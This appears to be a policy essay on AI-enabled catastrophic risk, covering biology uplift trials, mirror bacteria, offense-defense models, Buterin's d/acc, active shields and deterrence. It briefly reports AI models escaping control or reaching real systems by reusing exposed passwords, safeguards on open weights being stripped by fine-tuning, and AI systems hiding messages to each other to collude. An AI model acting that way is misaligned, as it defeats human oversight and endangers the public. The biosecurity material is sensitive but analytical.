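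So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, Hong and colleagues would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. On average, they expected 27 percent of participants to finish with AI and 12 percent without, both higher than the actual rates. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared novices using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with novices using the internet alone, but it was too small to give a statistically significant result.

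The benefit is much larger for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets where the two could be compared, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

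One possible explanation for why so much knowledge helped so little in the lab is that the work also requires tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing a task or watching someone else do it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, notes in an account of the trial that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But answering an expert's well-framed question is different from helping a beginner who doesn't know what has gone wrong.

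A second explanation is that the models were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' chats and finds frequent bad advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method for one of the tasks. Models from 2026 gave the correct advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result is already out of date. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on attackers' inexperience as a defense, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Only a new trial with current models can show how much of the gap remains.

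It may also be more important to study experts than novices, because a trained biologist can spot a bad answer, ask a better question and carry out the instructions. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes the five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, all of which involved scientists using Claude. There are far fewer experts than novices, so a large gain for experts adds fewer new attackers, but each starts much closer to success.

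The developers' own ratings reflect this uncertainty. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, partly because, according to Zhang and colleagues, it had noticeably helped novices in the company's trials on acquiring biological weapons. That July, OpenAI began, as a precaution, to treat its most capable system as "High" risk in biology, one tier below "Critical", though it had no firm evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve good or harmful ends when they come from users the company flags as high-risk.

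### Mirror life

Most pathogens would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, but mirror life might reach it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each major kind. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial cell with all of these molecules reversed.

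Nobody has made a mirror cell. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked toward making one, warned in *Science* against trying. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror-image molecules. The viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect or digest mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

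They also judged that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. On present knowledge, mirror life is therefore not a cheap weapon. But its cost would fall abruptly after the first success, because living cells copy themselves and anyone who obtained a sample would not have to repeat the research. AI might shorten the timeline by helping with design, but no public trial has measured whether it does.

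### AI as the weapon

An AI system could itself be the weapon if its owner orders it to attack or if it escapes the owner's control. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Producing such a weapon means training a model. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued and chip prices stayed the same, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in a little over two years and $100,000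 in under seven. Cheaper chips would make costs fall faster. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it may not hold exactly for skills like hacking. The same trend weakens any control that works by limiting access to chips.

Most attackers would download a model rather than train one. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model. The research group that reviewed Mythos Preview estimated in October 2025 that downloadable models caught up with the best closed ones after about three months on average. With that lag, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive early in 2027. The average is based on general benchmarks and may understate the lag in a specialized field like hacking, but even a year would leave little time to prepare.

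No company can monitor or withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, and the model's safeguards are easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. They concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire such agents, however robust the models' safeguards.

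### Nielsen's argument about obedient AI

Much work on AI safety aims to make AI do what its users or developers intend. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a large part of the danger would remain even if this work succeeded. He is writing about future systems that far outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system could do immense harm by perfectly obeying a group like Aum Shinrikyo. He sees the underlying issue as how much power the system confers, whether on its user or on itself.

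The argument starts from the observation that a deep understanding of nature serves good and bad ends alike. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine, materials and computing, and also to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have gained the benefits without making the weapons possible. As understanding grows, so does the damage that one person or a small group can do. At some point people may discover what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, meaning simple, inexpensive instructions that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Advanced AI would speed up discovery in general, including the discovery of any such recipe.

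Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but Nielsen points out that the atomic bomb would once have seemed absurd to anyone who didn't know the physics, because two inert lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, destroy a city when someone brings them together in the right way. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and was the most senior American military officer in the Second World War, insisted as an expert in explosives that the bomb would never go off.

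Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on what people invented before it. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. Nielsen worries most about dominant recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. The only protection against them might be never to develop the science that leads to them.

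Nielsen admits he can't prove that such recipes exist. A detailed argument would have to describe one, which would be reckless, and any route a person can already describe doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. He suspects that people's views depend heavily on their training, with physicists and chemists more inclined than economists to believe that there are undiscovered cheap means of destruction. A more substantive objection is that science depends on slow experiments and observations as well as intelligence. Nielsen accepts that some bottlenecks would remain but expects AI to remove many of them. The laboratory trials give the objection some support for now, since AI improved novices' answers fourfold but barely improved their bench work.

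One reply from readers is that developers could train AI to refuse to invent anything that human institutions can't yet handle. People often see such dangers early, as they did with the nuclear chain reaction and mirror life, and a more intelligent system should see them even earlier. This would work if every powerful AI followed the rule. But Nielsen expects that armies, open-source developers and people who value truth above all else would draw the line in different places, and that removing a safeguard will remain much easier than building one. In a pluralist order, the community with the loosest rule would determine the level of risk for everyone.

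Another reply is that defenses built by ordinary institutions are imperfect and only delay catastrophe, whereas a very powerful and well-intentioned AI might give lasting protection. A critic answers that this AI would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. Others suggest instructing it to leave institutions alone and intervene only against threats to humanity's existence. Such an AI would be an artificial version of Alexander's UniGov, except that it could look for weapons, which UniGov has no power to do. It would need extraordinary agreement about who writes the instructions, and nobody has shown how to build it.

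A third reply is that AI could cause a catastrophe without any new invention, if people came to rely on robots and automated infrastructure and the systems running them acted together against humanity. That danger is real, but it requires AI to control much of the economy already, so a small group could not bring it about cheaply.

### From a cheap break-in to a cheap catastrophe

The measurements cover only parts of an attack. Zero Energy gives a price for breaking into a small, unmonitored simulated network. Hong and colleagues measured how well novices using 2025 models performed separate laboratory tasks in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory. Neither study tested concealment or the use of a weapon on a population, so public evidence on those two of the four stages is very thin.

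The hacks whose cost has been measured fall far short of devastation. At $168 each, 10,000 break-ins like those at Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million, which a small group could afford. But even NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017 and is often called the most damaging cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. That was roughly 0.01 percent of that year's world GDP, far below the decade-long fall of more than half in Bostrom's threshold. An attacker might get closer by disabling power grids, banking and supply chains together, or by interfering with nuclear weapons, but no published test shows that AI makes either cheap.

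Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, estimated that the risk of a serious epidemic over a century would rise from 14 to 63 percent if AI increased the number of people capable of a biological attack elevenfold. No experiment has yet confirmed an increase of that size. If the yearly risk rose only 1.4-fold, matching the improvement in the trial, the risk over a century would rise from 14 to about 19 percent. The 19 percent figure is based on novices using models that are now more than a year old, while the 63 percent figure assumes an AI that coaches well at every step. The risk from current models could lie anywhere between the two. Both figures cover serious epidemics, most of which would kill far less than 15 percent of humanity.

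A cheap attack can devastate civilization only if its effects spread by themselves or if the attacker can repeat it faster than the victims recover. A contagious pathogen or a mirror bacterium would spread by itself, and automated hacking might one day allow attacks to be repeated that quickly. In both cases, the outcome depends on how quickly the targets can protect themselves.

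## When defense can keep pace with attack

If communities could block cheap attacks affordably, a pluralist order would need much less policing. For example, nobody would have to search workshops for a pathogen that couldn't spread. Defense can also leave communities free to differ, because an air filter or a software patch protects a monastery and a free-trading city equally well. Whether defense can prevent devastation depends first on how much it costs compared with attack.

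### The cost of canceling an attack

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) expresses it for wars over territory as the cost of the forces the attacker needs, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the defender can cancel each dollar of attack for about 33 cents. If $1 million of attack overcomes $3 million of defenses, canceling each dollar costs the defender $3. A technology is offense-dominant when the defender's cost per dollar of attack is very high, or when no amount of money is enough.

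Defenders can survive even when defense costs more than attack, if they are much richer than their attackers. At $50 of defense per dollar of attack, a city of a million people could stop a $1 million attack for $50 per resident. But the attacker chooses the target, so if each of 1,000 such cities needs its own defenses, together they must spend $50 billion to stop the same attack.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

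*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe 2019) points out that a single ratio also hides the effect of scale. Attackers can go around a wall that covers half a border, so doubling the spending to cover the whole border can much more than double the protection. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940.

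Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers do not. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defenders find and fix D of them, also at random. As long as neither A nor D is larger than N:

expected number of zero-days = A × (N − D)/N

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defenders missed. The table gives the results for a program with 10 flaws when both sides put in equal effort.

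| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When attackers and defenders put little effort into searching for software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both sides gives attackers more zero-days, the flaws defenders have missed. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, defenders miss so few that further searching reduces the number of zero-days, eventually to zero. AI that makes searching easier for everyone would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

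Events in 2026 fit the model fairly well. Recorded vulnerabilities jumped after organizations began using Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that most software was still far from running out of undiscovered vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, which suggests that heavily checked code is closer to that point.

In the last column, an attacker who needs only one zero-day still has a 90 percent chance of getting it after the defenders have fixed nine flaws out of ten. When an attack needs only one success, defense helps little until it is nearly complete.

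The model assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently, but if both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers use AI to write much more code, defenders will have to find flaws faster than the new code introduces them.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the defensive phase also depends on organizations investing in defense, and that an attacker who spends anything has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds that attackers can use AI to make the defenders' AI less effective. It measures the arms race by dividing the attacker's gain from a little more AI by the defender's gain. The ratio includes a term for this loss of effectiveness. The term is zero when the defender uses no AI and grows as the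 defender relies more on it, so an early lead for defense may not last.

### Where more spending doesn't help the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the shift from offense to defense. A fully defended point must be safe, and a defender with enough money must be able to cover every point. Below that level of spending, the attacker must have gaps to exploit. Finally, an attack that fails at every point must fail overall.

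Missile defense probably violates the condition about covering every point. Suppose each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of destroying its missile, and every missile that survives hits the target. Against eight missiles, three interceptors per missile reduce the expected number of hits to one. Against 64 missiles, the defender needs six per missile to get the same result. An attacker who buys eight times as many missiles therefore forces the defender to buy 16 times as many interceptors, 384 instead of 24. A solid wall of interceptors might avoid this problem, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might avoid the problem, since they can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn.

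They leave pathogens for future work. Vaccines and drugs seem to fit the four conditions badly, because each works against only one pathogen or family of pathogens, and there is no practical limit to how many someone might design. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology currently favors offense and that AI may increase that advantage.

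Pathogens have only a few ways into the body. A filter removes particles from the air whether or not anybody knows what they are. A community that cannot prepare for every possible pathogen might still be able to guard the routes by which they spread.

Defenders can also stack imperfect defenses. If each of six layers independently stops nine attacks out of ten, one attack in a million gets through. The chance that at least one of a million attacks succeeds is then 63 percent, and a seventh layer would cut it to about 10 percent. Adding a few layers can therefore offset a large increase in the number of attacks, provided that the layers really are independent.

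*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a race between attackers breaking through layers of defense and defenders trying to detect them. In the model, a small change in the two sides' relative speed has as much effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. AI could speed up both sides, but defenders can also slow attackers down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the rate of transfers or locking accounts.

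When attacks are very cheap, defenders may do better to concentrate on recovery. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who divides money between finding weaknesses and responding to break-ins. At the lowest cost of attack in the model, the best plan puts all the additional money into response. This plan cuts the time that attackers control the system by 62 percent and the defender's total cost, including losses, by 38 percent, compared with a plan that improves only discovery. Recovery works for a hacked network because people can restore it, but defenders against a deadly pathogen must keep each outbreak small from the beginning.

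### Weakest members and shared defenses

In an order of many communities, it also matters who has to provide the defense. If each village on an island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch. But one laboratory can help every village at once by designing a vaccine and publishing the recipe.

Suppose a defense, like a sea wall, works only if all 1,000 communities maintain it, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them do is 0.004 percent. Now suppose a defense, like a vaccine, needs only one community to develop it, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one does is 99.996 percent. Pluralism is a handicap in the first case, but it helps in the second because many communities trying different approaches are more likely to find one that works.

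Software has features of both, because one developer can write a patch for everybody but each user has to install it. *the dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that attackers can reuse a method across many weak targets, while defense must work in each separate and messy setting. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) adds that communities with little technical expertise or poor internet access may be unable to use AI to protect themselves. Attackers could take over their computers and use them against everyone else.

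Other defenses protect the community that adopts them even if its neighbors do nothing. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person infects. If a community keeps R below 1, each imported case leads to a chain of 1/(1 − R) cases on average, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. The community can keep its borders open to a neighbor where the disease is spreading freely, although a steady flow of infected travelers would still cause deaths.

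A common authority should therefore prefer defenses that communities can buy for themselves or share freely. Where everyone is only as safe as the weakest member, the authority would have to impose a standard on everyone or pay for those who can't or won't meet it, and paying is easier to reconcile with pluralism.

### Whether attack can stay ahead for long

History gives some reason for optimism. Between 1400 and 2013, the yearly death rate in war mostly stayed between about 1 and 100 per 100,000 people, with no clear long-run trend, even as armies replaced swords with bombers. Since the 1970s, the cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

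One explanation is that attackers and defenders both adjust. Most attackers have something to protect, so they invest in defense too. Defenders also spend more when they have more to lose. Long-range rifles made American presidents easier to shoot, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than the carrier. On this view, people who predict disaster from a new weapon usually overlook these adjustments.

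But war deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense. Trenches gave defenders a great advantage in the First World War, and millions of soldiers died anyway. Death rates may mainly reflect how many lives states will sacrifice before they give up. They also come from a civilization that survived to keep records. Even the steady range covers a hundredfold difference, and its upper end is only 0.1 percent of the population in a year. Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent is 150 times higher.

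Defenses also take time to adjust, and an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. Better fortifications did not help peoples whom invaders had already wiped out. The theory is weakest for the apocalyptic residual, who have nothing they want to protect. A state might wait for a vaccine before releasing a pathogen that would otherwise kill its own citizens, but someone who wants everyone to die has no such reason to wait.

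Other critics deny that there is a single balance, because the ratio of attack costs to defense costs depends on who is attacking whom, for what purpose and over what ground. Suppose country X must spend three times as much to invade Y as Y must spend to stop it, but Y can invade X for a sixth of what X would have to spend on defense. The balance favors the defender when X attacks and the attacker when Y does. X may still prefer to strike first, because defending itself against Y costs it twice as much as attacking Y. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about hacking, where "the balance" can refer to the chance of an attack, the damage, the cost or the power to coerce. It describes the question of which side the balance favors as not very useful, since the goal is to improve defense either way.

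A better defense can even make an attack more likely. A government with biological weapons may hold back for fear of infecting its own people, and a vaccine that only it possessed would remove that fear. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a related danger in a model of two states. Both are best off when defense has a large advantage and worst off when offense has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When offense has a large advantage, wars are more likely but shorter and cheaper. A partial improvement in defense could therefore leave states worse off, although the model doesn't cover lone attackers with pathogens.

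Defense still has value despite these criticisms, but they are a reason to judge it separately for each weapon and each attacker. They are also a reason to share vaccines and patches openly, so that no community can attack others while only it is protected.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection comes first. For example, a fast, general method of making vaccines is much more useful if it arrives before cheap tools for designing pathogens than after.

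Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has built a broader program on this idea called d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that decentralized and liberal societies do best when defense is easy. He expects a war of all against all, ending in rule by the strongest, when defense is hard. His model of a well-defended free society is Switzerland, and he wants technology to protect other societies as mountains have protected the Swiss.

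Buterin has elsewhere summed up the approach as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", and he thinks each part of the name is necessary. In his view, spreading technology widely without favoring defense leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes power and never gives it up. Central control in the name of safety fails if the center is the source of danger. He also thinks trying to hold technology back cannot work forever, because whoever cheats will get ahead.

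This is close to what a pluralist order needs, but many useful tools aren't purely defensive. Software that finds flaws for developers to fix also finds them for attackers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that well-meant research on resilience may increase the risk. Corsi and colleagues regard AI as neutral in itself, but observe that exploiting one weakness usually takes less coordination than building a complete defense. The best candidates for d/acc are therefore things like air filters, which protect people and are nearly useless for hurting anyone.

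Buterin also proposes making the owner or operator of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would encourage defense while letting each community decide how to secure its laboratories and computers. The rule would work best for moderate disasters, since nobody could pay damages for a billion deaths and the courts might not survive to hear the case.

### Clean air, respirators and early warning

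Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, disputes a well-known scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens. He roughly estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected so they can isolate could reduce it threefold, and simple ways of boosting the immune system in the airways could reduce it 1.5-fold. He concludes that the combined 18-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

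An 18-fold reduction would only just contain measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so the reduction brings R down to between 0.7 and 1. If any one of the three measures did much less than he expects, measles would still spread. An attacker could also look for a pathogen that spreads faster than measles or travels by another route. For a disease like the original strain of Covid-19, with an R of about 3, the cleaner air alone would be enough if it reached most places where people catch the disease.

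The fourfold figure has some experimental support. The engineer William Wells installed ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia to kill germs in the air. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 percent of susceptible children in classrooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54 percent in classrooms without them. Later trials elsewhere found little benefit, possibly because the children were infecting one another on school buses. Air cleaning therefore has to cover most places where people share air, including homes, which makes it slow and expensive.

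Respirators are quicker to supply. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator cuts the wearer's exposure tenfold and a full-face one fiftyfold. At $40 each, reusable half-masks for all 8 billion people would cost $320 billion, about 0.3 percent of annual world GDP. Equipping only the tenth of the population that keeps food, water, power and hospitals running would cost $32 billion. Nobody can wear one while eating or sleeping, so respirators are better for keeping essential services going during an outbreak than for stopping it.

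Both respirators and isolation depend on knowing that an outbreak has begun. Standard PCR tests find only the genetic sequences they are designed to detect, but sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater or air samples can reveal a new pathogen. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak at a thousand cases instead of a million gives about a month's extra warning. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket air testers can detect a new virus a day after scientists sequence it. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak because air filters have already slowed it. Even if the other 40 percent took no precautions, the 60 percent who stayed home when infected could stop a disease with an R of up to 2.5.

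None of this requires a community to change its religion, economy or government, and a community that refuses the equipment mainly endangers its own members. Progress has been uneven, though. Early in 2025 Buterin reported advances in open-source vaccines and growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air, and OpenAI has since started a biodefense program. But the US government's proposed 2026 budget would have cut about 36 percent from the agency that funds work on developing vaccines and treatments for biological threats.

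### Secure software

Biological defenses increasingly run on computers, so an attacker might disable them by hacking. Buterin therefore lists secure computers among his preconditions for defense, along with local control of physical security and a public that hasn't been talked out of protecting itself. He expects computer security to strongly favor defenders in the end, because developers will be able to use AI to find every serious flaw in a program before they release it. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts.

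Some software already comes close to that standard. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann cite seL4, a small program that forms the core of an operating system, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. Its developers proved mathematically that it does what its specification requires, and it withstood a full-scale simulated attack. The proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware behaves as its designers describe. It took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI that can write computer-checked proofs should greatly reduce that work.

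Peterson and colleagues think adoption is a bigger obstacle than invention. Most techniques for building secure systems date from the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar industry has grown up on insecure foundations. A new company has little reason to pay for secure ones while attackers concentrate on larger firms, and once it is large, it can afford to manage the problem without fixing it. Peterson and colleagues expect organizations to respond to a major breach by spending even more on familiar methods that don't work, because an emergency seems the wrong time to try something unusual.

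They suggest growing secure systems inside insecure ones and switching over gradually, much as cities prepare for earthquakes by requiring owners to strengthen old buildings during other renovations. They consider the US electric grid the most urgent case. The insurer Lloyd's has estimated that a cyberattack on the grid could cost up to $1 trillion. That is about 1 percent of annual world GDP, far below Bostrom's threshold, but an attack that cut off power to several states for months could also cripple the response to a pandemic.

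### Active shields

Defenses can also seek out the weapon. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines built molecule by molecule. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes his warning about artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The shields would be protective machines, already in place throughout the environment, that detect and destroy such replicators.

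When Bostrom asked on a mailing list whether active shields were feasible, Sandberg (1997) compared them to immune systems, which work fairly well but consume a lot of energy and never stop every infection. He thought active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. An imperfect shield would be good enough against a pest that spreads slowly, but perhaps not against something that needs to escape only once.

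A shield that can destroy a weapon anywhere is itself dangerous if the wrong people control it, so Peterson and colleagues want to prevent any one party from doing so. Their aim is "mutually assured survival" in place of mutually assured destruction. Engineers would design the system in the open, using simulations, long before anyone could build it. All the major powers would then switch it on at the same moment. Its parts would monitor one another and the outside world, and act at once against any part that malfunctioned.

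The plan has a flaw. Once everyone knows how to build the system, whoever builds it first could use the same technology to attack. Even a peaceful power might strike for fear that another would. The paper acknowledges the problem: "We see no simple answer to this challenge."

The finished shield would also hold what they call an effective monopoly of force. It would be a common authority made of machines, far stronger than Alexander's UniGov, and would have to monitor activity on a molecular scale. Spreading control among many parties makes it harder for one of them to seize the shield. But a community that disagreed with the shield's rules could neither resist them nor move away, so its freedom would depend heavily on how narrow those rules were.

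Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* applies the same thinking to AI. It proposes many AI systems with different owners and goals that check one another, much as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. This would avoid a race to build one dominant AI, which might tempt rivals to attack before it was finished. But the systems might collude, since AI systems can already hide messages to each other in harmless-looking text. They would also have to notice an attack in time, and watching other AI systems does not reveal a person working alone in a laboratory.

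### Dispersal and space settlement

If defenses fail, separation between communities can limit the damage. Buterin values solar panels and batteries partly because they let a place keep its electricity when the grid goes down. A region that could also grow its own food and make its own medicines would be better able to close its borders during a pandemic. A pluralist order makes this independence easier than a tightly integrated world economy does, although communities would give up some gains from trade.

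Closing borders conflicts with the right of exit, but quarantine is a possible compromise. Communities could let people leave but require newcomers to isolate before entering. This would work for a disease with a short incubation period, but if people could carry the disease unnoticed for years, the wait would amount to a ban on moving.

Settling other planets would put some people out of reach of any pathogen released on Earth, since the journey to Mars, at more than half a year, would serve as a quarantine. But it would do very little to prevent civilizational devastation, because a million people on Mars would be only about 0.01 percent of humanity. Dispersal alone would keep an attack on Earth below Bostrom's threshold only if most of humanity lived elsewhere. A settlement could prevent extinction, but only if it could survive without supplies from Earth.

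Distance also does not protect against every weapon. Malicious software, for example, can reach Mars by radio in minutes. And more settlements would mean more places where someone could build a weapon far from anyone able to stop them.

### One weapon that defense can't stop

A single cheap, offense-dominant weapon could defeat the whole strategy. Perfect software does not stop a pathogen and clean air does not stop a swarm of drones, so an attacker who wants to destroy civilization will choose whichever weapon the defenses don't cover. Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin, if they exist, would be weapons of this kind.

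A defender's strength in one domain can sometimes make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles useless without making all of warfare easier for attackers. But a defender could lose a castle and still win the war. It is hard to see how strength elsewhere could make up for a pathogen that had already killed most of a community.

Partial defense can still reduce the risk. Suppose the yearly risk of devastation is 1 percent, with pathogens accounting for 0.6 percentage points and other weapons for the rest. Eliminating the other weapons would reduce the chance of devastation within a century from 63 to 45 percent, if attackers did not switch to pathogens. If they did switch, the gain would be smaller, and it could disappear for attackers able to use either.

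Mirror bacteria are the clearest known candidate for a weapon that gets past most defenses. Filters and ultraviolet light should work on them, because neither depends on which way round a molecule is built. But nobody can filter the air around every field and forest, so crops and wild plants would remain exposed. In July, the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported on a new paper suggesting that most antibiotics would not work against mirror bacteria. Buterin concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life. He does not think it would allow a sudden, complete victory over humanity, but a slow victory would still exceed Bostrom's threshold.

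Even an effective defense takes time to install. Buterin answers that AI would speed up defenders too. In the scenario he criticizes, the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, and he argues that the second-strongest could then surely put filters and sensors in buildings. That is a fair reply to the scenario, but it may not hold for a small group with a pathogen. Such a group needs no factories or permission, while its potential victims have to raise money, agree on standards and refit millions of buildings.

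How long a defense takes to install can matter as much as how well it works. Suppose the yearly risk of devastation starts at 1 percent and falls steadily to zero as owners refit their buildings. If they refit 2 percent of buildings a year, the work takes fifty years, and the chance of devastation during that time is 22 percent. If the work takes ten years, the chance is 5 percent. By comparison, a downloadable copy of today's best AI model may be only months away. Until a defense is in place, communities depend on attackers choosing not to strike or on someone stopping them first.

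## Deterrence between communities, and whom it cannot deter

A community that can't block an attack may still be able to deter one, which means using a threat to make attacking less attractive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favors halting advanced AI, distinguishes two kinds of deterrence in its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025). Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces the attacker that even a successful attack would leave them worse off. Where defenses are weak, communities have to rely on punishment.

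Punishment deters an attacker only under four conditions: the victim can tell who attacked, someone can still retaliate after the attack, the attacker believes that they would, and the attacker cares about what it would lose. From the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union met these conditions fairly well. Each could see where the other's missiles came from, each had submarines that would survive an attack, and both governments wanted their countries to survive.

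### When striking first becomes safe

The ability to retaliate took years of engineering. Bostrom notes that before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more toward a preemptive strike on Soviet nuclear forces in a crisis. Missile submarines helped change this because an attacker could not hope to find them all. The United States also briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, but this was very expensive and made an accidental or unauthorized attack more likely. Hardened silos protected missiles on land, but a side with enough of these missiles to be sure of retaliating might also have enough to disarm its rival.

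Technology could remove this protection without changing anyone's motives. Bostrom illustrates this with "safe first strike", an alternative Cold War in which submarines can be tracked and launches can be hidden. Nuclear weapons are also more fragile in this scenario, so one explosion destroys others over a wider area and neither side can be sure of retaliating.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. If waiting is safe, then:

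smallest prize worth attacking for = (I + (1 − π) × D)/π

The table sets D at 100 and I at 1.

| Chance that the strike disarms the victim | Smallest prize worth attacking for |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

But waiting may not be safe. If a strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the victim, the attacker's expected loss is 11. A government that sees an 11 percent chance of suffering the same damage from a rival's first strike expects to lose just as much by waiting, so it might attack even if it has nothing to gain.

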